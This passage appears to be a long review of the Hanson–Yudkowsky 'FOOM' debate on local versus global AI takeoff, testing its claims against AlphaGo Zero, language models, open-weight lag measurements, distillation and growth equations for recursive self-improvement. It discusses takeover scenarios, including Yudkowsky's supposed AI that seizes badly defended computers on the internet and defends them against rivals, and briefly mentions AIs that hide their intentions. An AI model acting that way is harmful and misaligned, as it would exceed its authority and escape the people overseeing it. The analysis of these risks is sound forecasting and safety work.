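AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, seemed to test the question directly. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and learned partly from human experts' games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days and became the strongest version so far, running on four of Google's specialised chips.

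Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program's success in his favour because it played better while ignoring the Go knowledge that players had built up over centuries. He understood Hanson's view to imply that such knowledge would prevent any rapid rise, and that a single laboratory would need components from many other companies. He also pointed out that Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human in two years, without any self-improvement. He admitted that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo, because progress was even faster than he had expected.

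Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed game, in which a program can generate all the practice it needs. He wrote that Hanson's side might now say some facts about the real world are hard to learn even for a mind that gets through centuries of human study in three days. If so, he wrote, people should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson answered that he had never denied the power of simple tools on particular tasks. Computers have long sorted lists and fit lines to data better than people can, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more tool of this kind. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and that the hard part is managing the complexity. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity that broad, powerful systems turn out to have, and he agreed that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

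Hanson had made a related argument about an earlier Go program in *How Different AGI Software*. He argued that one innovation can transform a single product but hardly changes a nation's output, which is the sum of a great many products. A general AI would need skill at almost every mental task in an economy, so he expected it to improve about as steadily as nations do. He said he would be persuaded otherwise by a data set of software projects in which some group of AI programs showed unusually wide scope and unusually large jumps. A reader offered an example from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program that beat the best human player had gained about 400 points on the Elo scale of playing strength in its last year. A couple of changes had contributed 80 points each, a few had contributed 25 to 35, and many had added less. Two changes thus supplied about two-fifths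 of the gain, so progress was less even than Hanson described but did not come from a single decisive insight.

AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that AI can do without accumulated human knowledge, though only in a domain with fixed rules and unlimited practice. One reader who leaned towards Hanson said he would change his mind if, over the long run, AI systems kept gaining ability without becoming more complex.

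### Language models by both standards

Hanson and Yudkowsky can each claim some support from large language models such as GPT-4. Nearly all of these models are based on the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It stacks many copies of one fairly simple block. Training begins with predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of human writing. A full-size training run takes so much hardware that few organisations can afford one.

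| Expectation | Whose | How language models compare |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI projects will import Cyc's facts | Hanson, 2008 | They do not fit. The models learn from ordinary text. |
| Computers will slowly take in the millions of separate algorithms in a human head | Hanson, 2011 | They fit badly. One training method produces many skills at once. |
| Broad ability comes mainly from vast content and computing power | Hanson, 2011 | They fit well so far. |
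| A good general design can absorb human knowledge by reading | Yudkowsky, 2011 | They fit, but need far more text than a person does. |
| A 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind as capable as a person's | Yudkowsky, 2008 | They do not fit so far. |
| One or two insights could put a single AI far ahead | Yudkowsky, 2011 | They do not fit so far. Google published the transformer, and its rivals built on it. |

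Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, commented under Yudkowsky's post that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had repeated the story of AlphaGo Zero. He said an off-the-shelf design with a great deal of computing power had again beaten specialised programs, without extra training for each task. Yudkowsky said much the same in a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, adding that Hanson had expected each field to need its own training. He recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without any part of the brain made for car design. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports searching the book for this argument without finding it. Yudkowsky had predicted that few insights would be needed, which is different from predicting that a simple design would work across many fields. But the models' breadth is still a problem for Hanson, whose praise of Cyc suggests he did not expect general learning from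 raw text to work so well.

The models rely on human content, as Hanson's view would suggest. When Google described its PaLM 2 model in 2023, it credited 18 people for work on the data, more than for the architecture. A commenter under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sided with Hanson on this point, arguing that the most useful systems of 2023 relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly did not produce new knowledge. Laboratories have since added training in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. This is closer to AlphaGo Zero's method, but it starts with a model already trained on more text than any person could read.

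Yudkowsky also turned out to be right about Cyc's hand-entered labels. A language model handles words as tokens with arbitrary numbers, so shuffling the numbers before training would not change how much it learns. It learns what "Paris" means from how people use the word in millions of passages, information that Cyc's hand-entered links could not supply. Hanson's suggestion that answering encyclopedia questions might be a good place to start has held up better than his defence of Cyc.

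Yudkowsky's expectations have fared worst on computing power. He thought that better algorithms would matter most, though he did not rule out a large organisation developing AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start. The scorecard estimates that the computing power behind leading training runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, about 65,000-fold in total, and that this growth was nearly always essential to the gains. By then Yudkowsky was attributing the dependence on hardware to the limits of human researchers. That explanation will be hard to test until someone finds a method that needs much less computing power. A commenter asked whether today's chips or today's papers would have helped the researchers of 2008 more, and guessed the papers.

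Readers also disagreed about how many insights separate one model from the next. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, which sounds like Hanson's view. A commenter replied that most of these were engineering to make a larger model run, and expected the lasting difference to be two ideas at most. Both could be right, since getting one idea to work on thousands of chips may take a hundred fixes. The number of insights is therefore a poor sign unless the two sides agree beforehand on what to count.

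In *AI risk again*, Hanson (2023) wrote that the new chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, which were broadly able agents that improve themselves and hide their intentions. A few days later he considered the claim that, with enough data and hardware, models that predict the next token would match or surpass people. He said this alone would not be enough for a foom, because such a system would also need great skill at designing and testing alternative system architectures, and even then it might not succeed. That skill is a sign he stated explicitly. Since then, programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine have come closer to it by redesigning and testing their own agents, though not yet the underlying models.

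Yudkowsky has said he was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity general ability required and how fast it grew with computing power alone. He came to think it more plausible that a system could reach human level and go somewhat beyond it without improving itself, and could stay there for a while before any intelligence explosion. In 2008 he had ruled out an AI that climbs smoothly past average human ability and never explodes. If he now allows a long pause before the explosion, smooth progress past human level doesn't count against his view as quickly, because observers would have to wait to see whether an explosion follows.

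## Whether improvements stay in one project or spread

Whether an AI starts rapidly improving itself early or after a long pause, it gets far ahead of everyone only if others cannot quickly copy its improvements. In arguing about copying, Hanson and Yudkowsky both cited how software developers were behaving in 2008, so what developers have done since tests this part of the debate more directly than it tests the claims about self-improvement.

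### Minds that cannot trade

In chapter 37 of Hanson and Yudkowsky (pp. 278–280), Yudkowsky argued that AIs of different designs would find it very hard to share what they had learned. He imagined two AIs that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so they in effect think in different languages, even if both run the same source code. Because they saw the same apple at the same moment, they could match their concepts of it, and from many such matches they could slowly build a common language. If their designs also differed, he thought this would take so much work that hardly anyone would bother.

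Yudkowsky offered the AI programs of 2008 as evidence. Someone writing a chess program could find a database of recorded games, but not a database of what another program had learned from them. It was easier to have the new program learn from the raw examples itself, and cheaper computing would make that easier still.

Improvements to code face the same barrier. An AI can change its own program immediately, but it would have to rework the change before an AI with a different program could use it. Yudkowsky granted that a general insight, such as a better algorithm for a task that many minds perform, would spread more easily, but he pointed out that few algorithms had ever come into general use. An AI that could understand such an insight and fit it into its own program could also do AI theory, and he expected the explosion to begin at that point. He concluded that an AI would mostly keep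 the gains from improving itself, and that those gains would compound.

Yudkowsky told readers they could see the barrier by looking at how little the field's programs shared (p. 288), and he wrote that it would keep gains local unless conditions changed drastically. Routine reuse of what other developers' systems have learned is therefore a sign against his view, and he came close to saying so. He allowed one exception, for AIs that share a design and whose makers intend them to trade.

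Yudkowsky doubted that a market of specialised AIs would ever form, which is one reason he ruled out the scenario he attributed to Hanson. He argued that a human skill depends on many parts of the brain exchanging information. Expecting human-like skill in a single field, he wrote, is like expecting a world economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs (p. 277). Deep Blue could beat people at chess in its own inhuman way, but he thought an AI that did biology research as people do would need a whole mind, which could learn many other jobs. By implication, a first-rate AI biologist that was helpless at everything else would be evidence against his view.

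Yudkowsky did not think people would be safe even if he was wrong about trade (pp. 282–283). AIs that shared improvements with one another could pass very few of them to brain emulations and almost none to living people, because nobody designed the brain to be upgraded. He compared humanity in such an economy to a country that cannot receive investment or adopt new technology. A global takeoff would spread the gains among AIs and their owners, but not necessarily to everyone else.

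### Designs that converge

Hanson replied three days later (chapter 44, pp. 339–341) that almost every new technology starts out in a confusing variety of styles and then settles on one. Early inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. As people learn what works, they benefit from using what others use, and the popular approach takes over. Firms then compete on small variations, and those that keep odd standards end up on the margins.

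Hanson thought the incompatible designs Yudkowsky had seen at conferences were what visionaries could be expected to produce. He added that AI researchers neglected compatibility because they cared more about writing papers than building real systems, whereas commercial software developers try much harder to match standards. He expected any capable AI to need a great deal of content, so a loner starting from scratch would rarely beat a group whose members could build on one another's work.

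Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data or data its parents have prepared. Hanson replied that a baby does get raw data, but it also inherits expectations about which patterns matter, and its parents direct its attention and tell it a great deal. An AI would likewise have to find a way to inherit much of what people already know.

Two days earlier, Hanson had written that he expected the next jump to be worldwide rather than local unless the new barriers to sharing information were "closer to the human-chimp barrier than to the farming and industry barriers" (p. 300). Chimpanzees have lived near people for as long as there have been people and have copied almost nothing important from them. Farmers' neighbours could copy farming, and other countries copied Britain's factories, though this took a long time. Hanson gave no way to measure these barriers. The natural measure is how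 long rivals take to match what the leader can do, compared with how fast the leader is improving.

### What widens a winner's lead

Early in the exchange (chapter 4, pp. 12–14), Hanson asked readers to imagine several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He listed fifteen factors that affect how much better the best product will be than the rest. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added several of his own. The table below covers the factors that are easiest to observe in AI. Its right-hand column is an inference from Hanson's descriptions.

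| Factor | Effect on the winner's lead | What an observer could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Information leaks | Narrow it, because rivals copy the best | How long rivals take to match a new ability |
| Shared standards | Narrow it, because rivals can understand and use what leaks | Whether projects use the same designs and tools |
| Cumulative advantage | Widens it, because past wins help to produce the next one | Whether the same project keeps winning, and by more each time |
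| Lumpy design | Widens it, because quality depends on a few crucial choices | Whether gains come from a few big ideas or many small ones |
| Unequal resources | Widen it | How unevenly money and computing power are spread |

Hanson thought these factors explained why some past innovations had a single winner. For example, one form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth. The gains from farming and industry were shared far more equally, which he attributed mainly to information leaking much more easily, partly because people shared more standards. He thought this was a good sign for the future.

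One factor Yudkowsky added was the difference between designs and hardware. Many parties can use a good design at once unless patents prevent it, but two parties can't both have full use of the same computer. An AI that took over all the badly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. Another factor was how competitors see the race. People who expect to share in a steady stream of gains are more likely to share information than people racing to be first to the "Holy Grail", and he thought AI projects with different values would cooperate less than Engelbart and his fellow scientists had.

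### Large discoveries and large tasks

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* (2018), Hanson wrote that the main reason he could understand for expecting a local takeoff was that AI progress might be lumpy, with a few unusually large advances, one of which could put a team far ahead. He still thought, as in 2011, that innovation usually comes in small pieces, but he accepted exceptions such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

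Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as an example of a large package. Hanson compared it to a single big earthquake, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. On Sam Harris's podcast, Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind short of the end of the world, and Hanson proposed a test using existing data. In most fields, citations follow nearly the same distribution once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If AI research were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should attract an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson expected that they would not.

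This is the most precise sign that either man proposed, but it misses the discoveries that put a project far ahead, because the project keeps them to itself and nobody cites an unpublished discovery. Hanson noted that citations might depend on how a paper ranks in its field rather than on how large an advance it makes, in which case every field would show the same curve, though he thought this unlikely. A reader raised a different problem, using the first nuclear bomb as an example. Many small improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield, until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. An even spread of small discoveries can therefore still produce a sudden jump in what a system can do.

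In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson turned from the size of discoveries to the size of tasks. He was discussing a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected powerful AI to consist of many narrow services, such as translation, planning or software testing, often from separate firms. Learning a task would be a separate service from doing it, so AI could improve AI without any single system improving itself. This resembles the economy of specialised AIs that Yudkowsky had ruled out.

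Drexler's critics made a case much like the toaster argument. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that deep learning had repeatedly shown that one system trained to do a whole job outperforms one assembled from separate parts. He expected services to come first, and a single general agent to do better than them at most tasks once developers could build one. Another critic argued that if many services needed similar abilities, merging them would be more efficient. Hanson compared these arguments to Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end with a few giant firms. Economists find that firms tend to make what they must coordinate closely with their main decisions, or what is hard to specify in a contract, and buy the rest. Hanson thought AI developers would face the same choice, and that people overestimate how easy it is to make large systems without internal structure.

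So far Yudkowsky and the critics of Drexler have been more right than Hanson about whether one system would handle many kinds of tasks. The leading AI products of 2026 are general models, and a single model can write programs, solve mathematical problems and follow instructions for assembling furniture. But several rival firms sell such models. Efficiency may favour a few large systems over thousands of small ones without favouring a single winner. In 2008, neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described close competition between general systems.

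### Copying one model into another

Designs have converged much as Hanson predicted, with the transformer as the common standard. Developers of open-weight models also publish the parameters, the numbers that hold everything a model learned in training, and anyone can download them and continue training. A small company can start with the results of a training run it could never have afforded. In 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody could buy learned content off the shelf and plug it into a new system. Now people can get it free, so the condition he described has changed drastically.

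Yudkowsky's account of why trading is hard has held up better. A developer can adopt a whole model, but can't easily remove what one model knows about chemistry and insert it into another. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* wrote that exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed nearly impossible except by training one on the other's outputs, whereas people can combine image generators' abilities by averaging their parameters. Engineers have since merged language models this way too, but it works mainly when the models descend from the same pretrained model, which fits Yudkowsky's exception for AIs that share a design. Most large developers also still gather their own text and pay for their own training, so they repeat the learning from raw examples, as he expected.

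Developers can get around the barrier through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another model's answers to a large number of questions. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models that it had trained on worked solutions written by its own model, R1. The learned skill carried over even though the three companies had built their models separately.

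Distillation works because models trained on human writing all read and write English, and most can also read and write computer code. They don't need the special language Yudkowsky thought separate minds would require to share knowledge. The student forms its own concepts from the teacher's written reasoning, much as people learn from books, without access to the teacher's inner concepts. In the 2008 posts on sharing, neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky considered that AIs might learn from one another in this way.

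A rival can imitate only a model whose answers it can see. This matters a great deal for a local takeoff, because a project that sold no access would be safe from this kind of copying. Copying also gives the student at most what the teacher knows, so it helps followers catch up more than it helps them take the lead. In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, devoted a newsletter to whether Chinese and open-model companies could compete with the frontier through distillation. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the followers' speed distillation explains, because developers seldom publish exactly what they trained on.

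### How far behind the followers are

The time that open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is a good measure of information leaks. A closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls or authorises. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January to late May, it identified the best open-weight model available and the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six months when the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than that of the model it was catching up to. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

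Epoch AI's table contains an example of such a lag. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so by these estimates Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind when it came out. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar lags when it compared models' hacking skills in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5,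 which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

CAISI, the American government's counterpart, also tested GLM-5.2 and judged its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier (CAISI, 2026).

| Measure | Followers | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, index of many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
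| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs, 2026 | Open-weight models | About 7 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |

These figures probably make the followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI warned that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their makers tune them harder for the public tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private benchmarks and estimated that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though the hosting services that some private testers use may also make open models look worse. AISI, however, thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its methods to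 them.

Commercial use also offers evidence of whether improvements spread. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By contrast, in their view, nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the stir it caused in January 2025. They are industry analysts and their claim covers "many" tasks, so it does not show that open models have fully caught up.

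A lag of four to seven months, even if the true figure is twice that, is much closer to the farming and industry barriers than to the barrier between humans and chimpanzees. Followers keep reaching the level the leaders had reached earlier. Of the evidence from the check on sharing, this is the strongest for Hanson's view.

This evidence comes from a period before any takeoff, though. People do the copying, by reading papers, changing employers and running training jobs that last weeks or months. If the leaders improved twice as fast and the followers took just as long to copy them, the average gap on Epoch AI's index would grow from eight points to about sixteen. A gap that keeps widening in ability while staying constant in months would therefore be an early sign in favor of Yudkowsky's view. The figures so far show no such trend. The general lag has grown slightly since 2025, and the lag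 in hacking skills has shrunk.

### Who has been in front

If advantages accumulate, the same project should keep winning, by a growing margin. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its index from March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models have led since then, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

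The count exaggerates the turnover among firms, because a firm often replaces its own leader. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 overtook it, so OpenAI held the top place for 194 days in a row. Many changes of leader were also too small to be certain. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the lead passed back and forth between Google and OpenAI as successive models scored 153.5, 154.2, 156.6 and 159.4, but the uncertainty range for each score spans ten points or more. Epoch AI says that several leads would last somewhat longer if it counted only clear changes. Even so, a local takeoff would appear in these data as one firm pulling steadily away from the rest, and no firm has done that.

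GPT-4 is the best candidate for a large lump, but it has had no equal since, so it should change little by Hanson's standard of two big lumps in a row. AISI reported that two models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill since its testing began in 2023. That was a large lump, but neither company gained a long lead over the other because both reached it in the same month. AISI cautioned that the lag it had measured does not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps as quickly.

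The lead has stayed within one country much more consistently than within one firm. Epoch AI found that developers in the United States had made every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. If a country's developers count as one project, this is some evidence of cumulative advantage. It fits Shulman's idea that a government might back one effort better than it fits Hanson's trading world or Yudkowsky's single AI.

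### Computing power and hidden models

Computing power is the clearest obstacle to the spread of gains, because a rival that learns exactly how a model works still can't train it without the hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, and that demand for running AI models seemed to be growing much faster than the supply of hardware. In Yudkowsky's terms, hardware is a resource that one party can keep from others.

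The followers have needed surprisingly little computing, however. Epoch AI's rough estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, a little over a quarter as many, and scored 22 points higher. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scored about the same as Kimi K2.5 but took about 86 times as many operations, by a more speculative estimate. Where a follower trains on a leader's outputs, these figures leave out the computing that produced the outputs. Still, they suggest that concentrated hardware helps a firm reach a new level first but doesn't keep others from that level for long.

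Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected the AI race to cost this much. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that describes the typical local scenario as one AI and a small team that start with tiny resources and then find a big innovation in software. The leaders of 2026 are among the best-funded projects in the world. A surprise from a small, unknown team is therefore less likely, but a project that did break away would begin with far more computing power than in Hanson's scenario.

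Since Google published the transformer, secrecy has grown along with the cost. Epoch AI's table has no estimate of the training computation for most closed models of late 2025 and 2026. This fits fairly well with Yudkowsky's guess that people racing for a great prize would share less than fellow scientists. Epoch AI also says that the leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its measure of the lag may be too low. Its tables list an early version of Mythos Preview and an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind, both without a score on the index.

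The leaks between projects that Hanson described are much weaker when nobody outside a laboratory can use its model, and the laboratory can use that model to help develop the next one. If a laboratory uses a model for three months before selling it, and a rival matches it five months after that, the laboratory's lead was eight months, although public benchmarks would show only five. To test for a local takeoff, observers would need to know when each laboratory first used a model as well as when it went on sale.

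## Returns on cognitive reinvestment

A laboratory that uses its best model in private gains a growing lead only if the model's work improves its successor. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about that improvement mostly by analogy. Yudkowsky (2013) recast the issue as a question about investment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asking how much thinking ability a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve how it thinks.

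Yudkowsky used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for the further gains a mind makes by using its added ability to improve itself. The mind might acquire more computing power, run on faster chips or rewrite its algorithms. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design a better machine, so that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers later identified the assumption behind Good's argument, that a given increase in a designer's intelligence must produce an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether any existing observations bear on that assumption.

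He sketched three possible answers and tied each to a value of k. The first was that returns might be so low that the process fizzles out. On many problems in computer science, each further step in performance takes several times as much computing as the one before, so the gain grows only as the logarithm of the work. An AI that put 1,000 units of work into itself would gain 6.908 units of ability. If it added those to its work and tried again, the gain would rise only to 6.915, and further rounds would add almost nothing. In that case, engineers could build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies of it would achieve little more than one.

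Returns might instead be just high enough for steady exponential growth, as in the world economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. Yudkowsky himself argued that returns are high and arrive quickly, because an AI can rewrite its code or rent more machines without waiting for a new chip factory.

### Evidence from chess, brains, chips and science

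Chess programs offer some support for both low and high returns. Each time the computing power of an unchanged program doubles, its Elo rating rises by about the same amount, so steady gains in rating require exponential growth in computing power. Better algorithms brought much larger gains. Deep Blue performed 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of about 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor that performed 2.4 billion. Deep Rybka 3 had a fifth of the computing power and a rating about 500 points higher, a gap at which the stronger player takes about 95 per cent of the game points.

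Elo is an awkward unit for this purpose, though. A given rating gap always corresponds to the same odds of winning, so a straight line in Elo might be a steep curve in another measure of skill. The better algorithms also came from people, so chess shows what human effort achieves rather than what a program gains by improving itself. Yudkowsky observed that chess programs improved faster once their authors began publishing the code. He said this and Hanson's argument about shared standards had made a global takeoff seem "not completely unthinkable" to him.

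Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was the growth of the human brain. In 2008 he had argued that evolution did not slow down as brains got better, and in 2013 he added an argument from energy. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking were worth little, a mutation that let the brain do the same work with slightly less energy would lead to smaller brains, just as a household with bright enough rooms spends less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concluded that better wiring must have made extra size more worthwhile, an effect called the Jevons paradox. In an AI, a better algorithm might likewise raise the value of extra hardware.

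One objection is that selection may have acted much more strongly on brains than on anything else once our ancestors were competing mainly by their wits. In that case a great deal of selection might have produced only modest gains in thinking, which would mean diminishing returns. Yudkowsky answered with population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of N. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 768 generations. He argued that evolution would have nearly stopped if the benefit of each new mutation had shrunk much.

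Yudkowsky's evidence from human evolution gives a lower bound only on gains in reproductive success, which can differ from gains in thinking ability. A slightly cleverer ape might have had many more offspring because mates preferred clever partners, and Yudkowsky accepted that any such effect weakens his evidence. He also acknowledged that brain size provides very little quantitative information. The evidence rules out that human intelligence needed a brain a hundred times larger, but Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and brain size correlates only weakly with IQ among living people, at about 0.3.

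In 2008, a reader had objected that only the winners of an unlikely evolutionary race can look back on it. Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in 2012. If intelligence requires several very improbable steps, those steps should be spread roughly evenly over the history of the few planets that complete them all. Yudkowsky concluded that the few million years between our ape-like ancestors and modern humans were too short to contain one. An improbable step could still lie earlier, for example before the first mice, and he thought an AI project might get stuck there.

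Intel's research budget grew exponentially, but the computing power of its chips grew faster. Shulman remarked that Intel does not employ 343 million people, presumably the number it would have if its staff had grown as fast as its chips' computing power. This suggests high returns on engineering, though each generation of chips also depended on better machinery and materials from other companies.

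Science is the strongest case for low returns. The number of papers published worldwide doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He cited the economist Tyler Cowen's figures for total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In the United States it grew by 0.75 per cent a year before the 1970s and 0.25 per cent a year afterwards. Exponentially more research may therefore have produced roughly constant progress, or less. Yudkowsky suspected that social friction reduces the average scientist's contribution about as fast as new scientists arrive. He also mentioned a less cynical explanation, that the easy discoveries came first. The difference matters for AI, because a single machine might escape the friction but would face the same shortage of easy discoveries.

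Yudkowsky did not think anyone could settle the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment by counting the cases on each side. The cases involve different investments, such as more computing, better algorithms or more researchers, so he expected no single law of growth to cover them all. A good theory of how thinking produces results would have to fit every case.

### Writing down the curve

Yudkowsky illustrated such a theory with a conversation he had had with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had drawn a chart on which Moore's law continued at its usual pace past the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked whether that made sense, and Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky disagreed, since he expected the trend to speed up once computers did the research. If the engineers ran on their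 own chips, as in his Intel example, a doubling that took 18 months would be followed by one of 9 months and one of 4.5, and computing speed would reach infinity after 36 months.

Yudkowsky did not believe the figure of 36 months but thought the direction was right. For Moore's law to keep its old pace, chips would have to become much harder to improve just as AIs took over the research, which would be a strange coincidence.

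This dispute rests on a disagreement about method. Hanson relied on the outside view, which predicts a case from how similar cases turned out and ignores the details that seem to make it special. Experiments show that it works well for everyday forecasts, such as when people will finish their Christmas shopping. Yudkowsky appealed to the economist Robert Lucas, who pointed out in 1976 that the known trade-off between inflation and unemployment came from a period when the American central bank was trying to hold inflation down. When the bank stopped trying, people changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. In the same way, Yudkowsky argued, growth trends that unchanged human brains produced may not hold if the brains change.

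Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's method, arguing that anyone can invent new abstractions, so people should first show that theirs are useful in familiar cases. When Yudkowsky wrote in his draft that Hanson's model of an em economy neglected larger, faster and better-designed minds, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not imply that it is negligible, since every model leaves out something important. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought these omissions all biased the forecast downwards.

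Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its return curve, meaning how much ability a given investment of thought yields, and then state which observations would refute it. Someone who expects a fizzle because every gain requires exponentially more investment has to explain why human intelligence did not need an exponentially larger brain. Someone who expects an explosion has to explain why so many more scientists have not produced much faster progress. This is the closest either man came to a procedure for settling the debate. Its usefulness is seriously limited because people with much the same brains did nearly all the research on record, so two curves can both fit everything those people achieved and still give completely different predictions for better minds.

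### The growth equation

Economists already had an equation that could serve as such a curve. Charles Jones used it in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, applied it to AI. In its usual form it is

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · L^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, measured by how much less computing a laboratory needs to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Better algorithms have since cut the computing needed to train a model to its level by a factor of about 700, so A has risen about 700-fold by that measure. L is the amount of research labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how adding researchers affects the pace of progress. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's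 work. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers only double the pace. The exponent φ describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones. It is positive if they help and negative if the easiest discoveries are gone.

As long as people do the research, L depends on hiring. Suppose AI does all of it on a fixed stock of machines. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same machines do twice as much research, so L grows in proportion to A and the equation becomes

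dA/dt ∝ A^(φ + λ)

The growth rate, which is dA/dt divided by A, then rises as A rises only if φ + λ is greater than 1. For φ below 1, this is the same as saying that

r = λ / (1 − φ)

is greater than 1. In words, r is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. Shulman's condition for em researchers in 2008, that the number each machine can run must rise in proportion to the research already done, is the case where r is exactly 1.

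The simplest example sets φ to 0, so r equals λ. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table uses a first doubling time of one year.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 15 per cent longer | 42 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 12 months | 10 years |
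| 1.2 | About 13 per cent shorter | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

At r = 1.2 any number of doublings would fit into less than eight years, although real software would reach some limit first. At r = 0.8 progress slows but never stops, and A keeps growing as the fifth power of time. An r below 1 is therefore milder than a k below 1, which makes a process die out once outside help ends. The table fits poorly with Yudkowsky's choice between stalling and exploding, because r must be fairly far from 1 in either direction to produce anything as dramatic as he expected.

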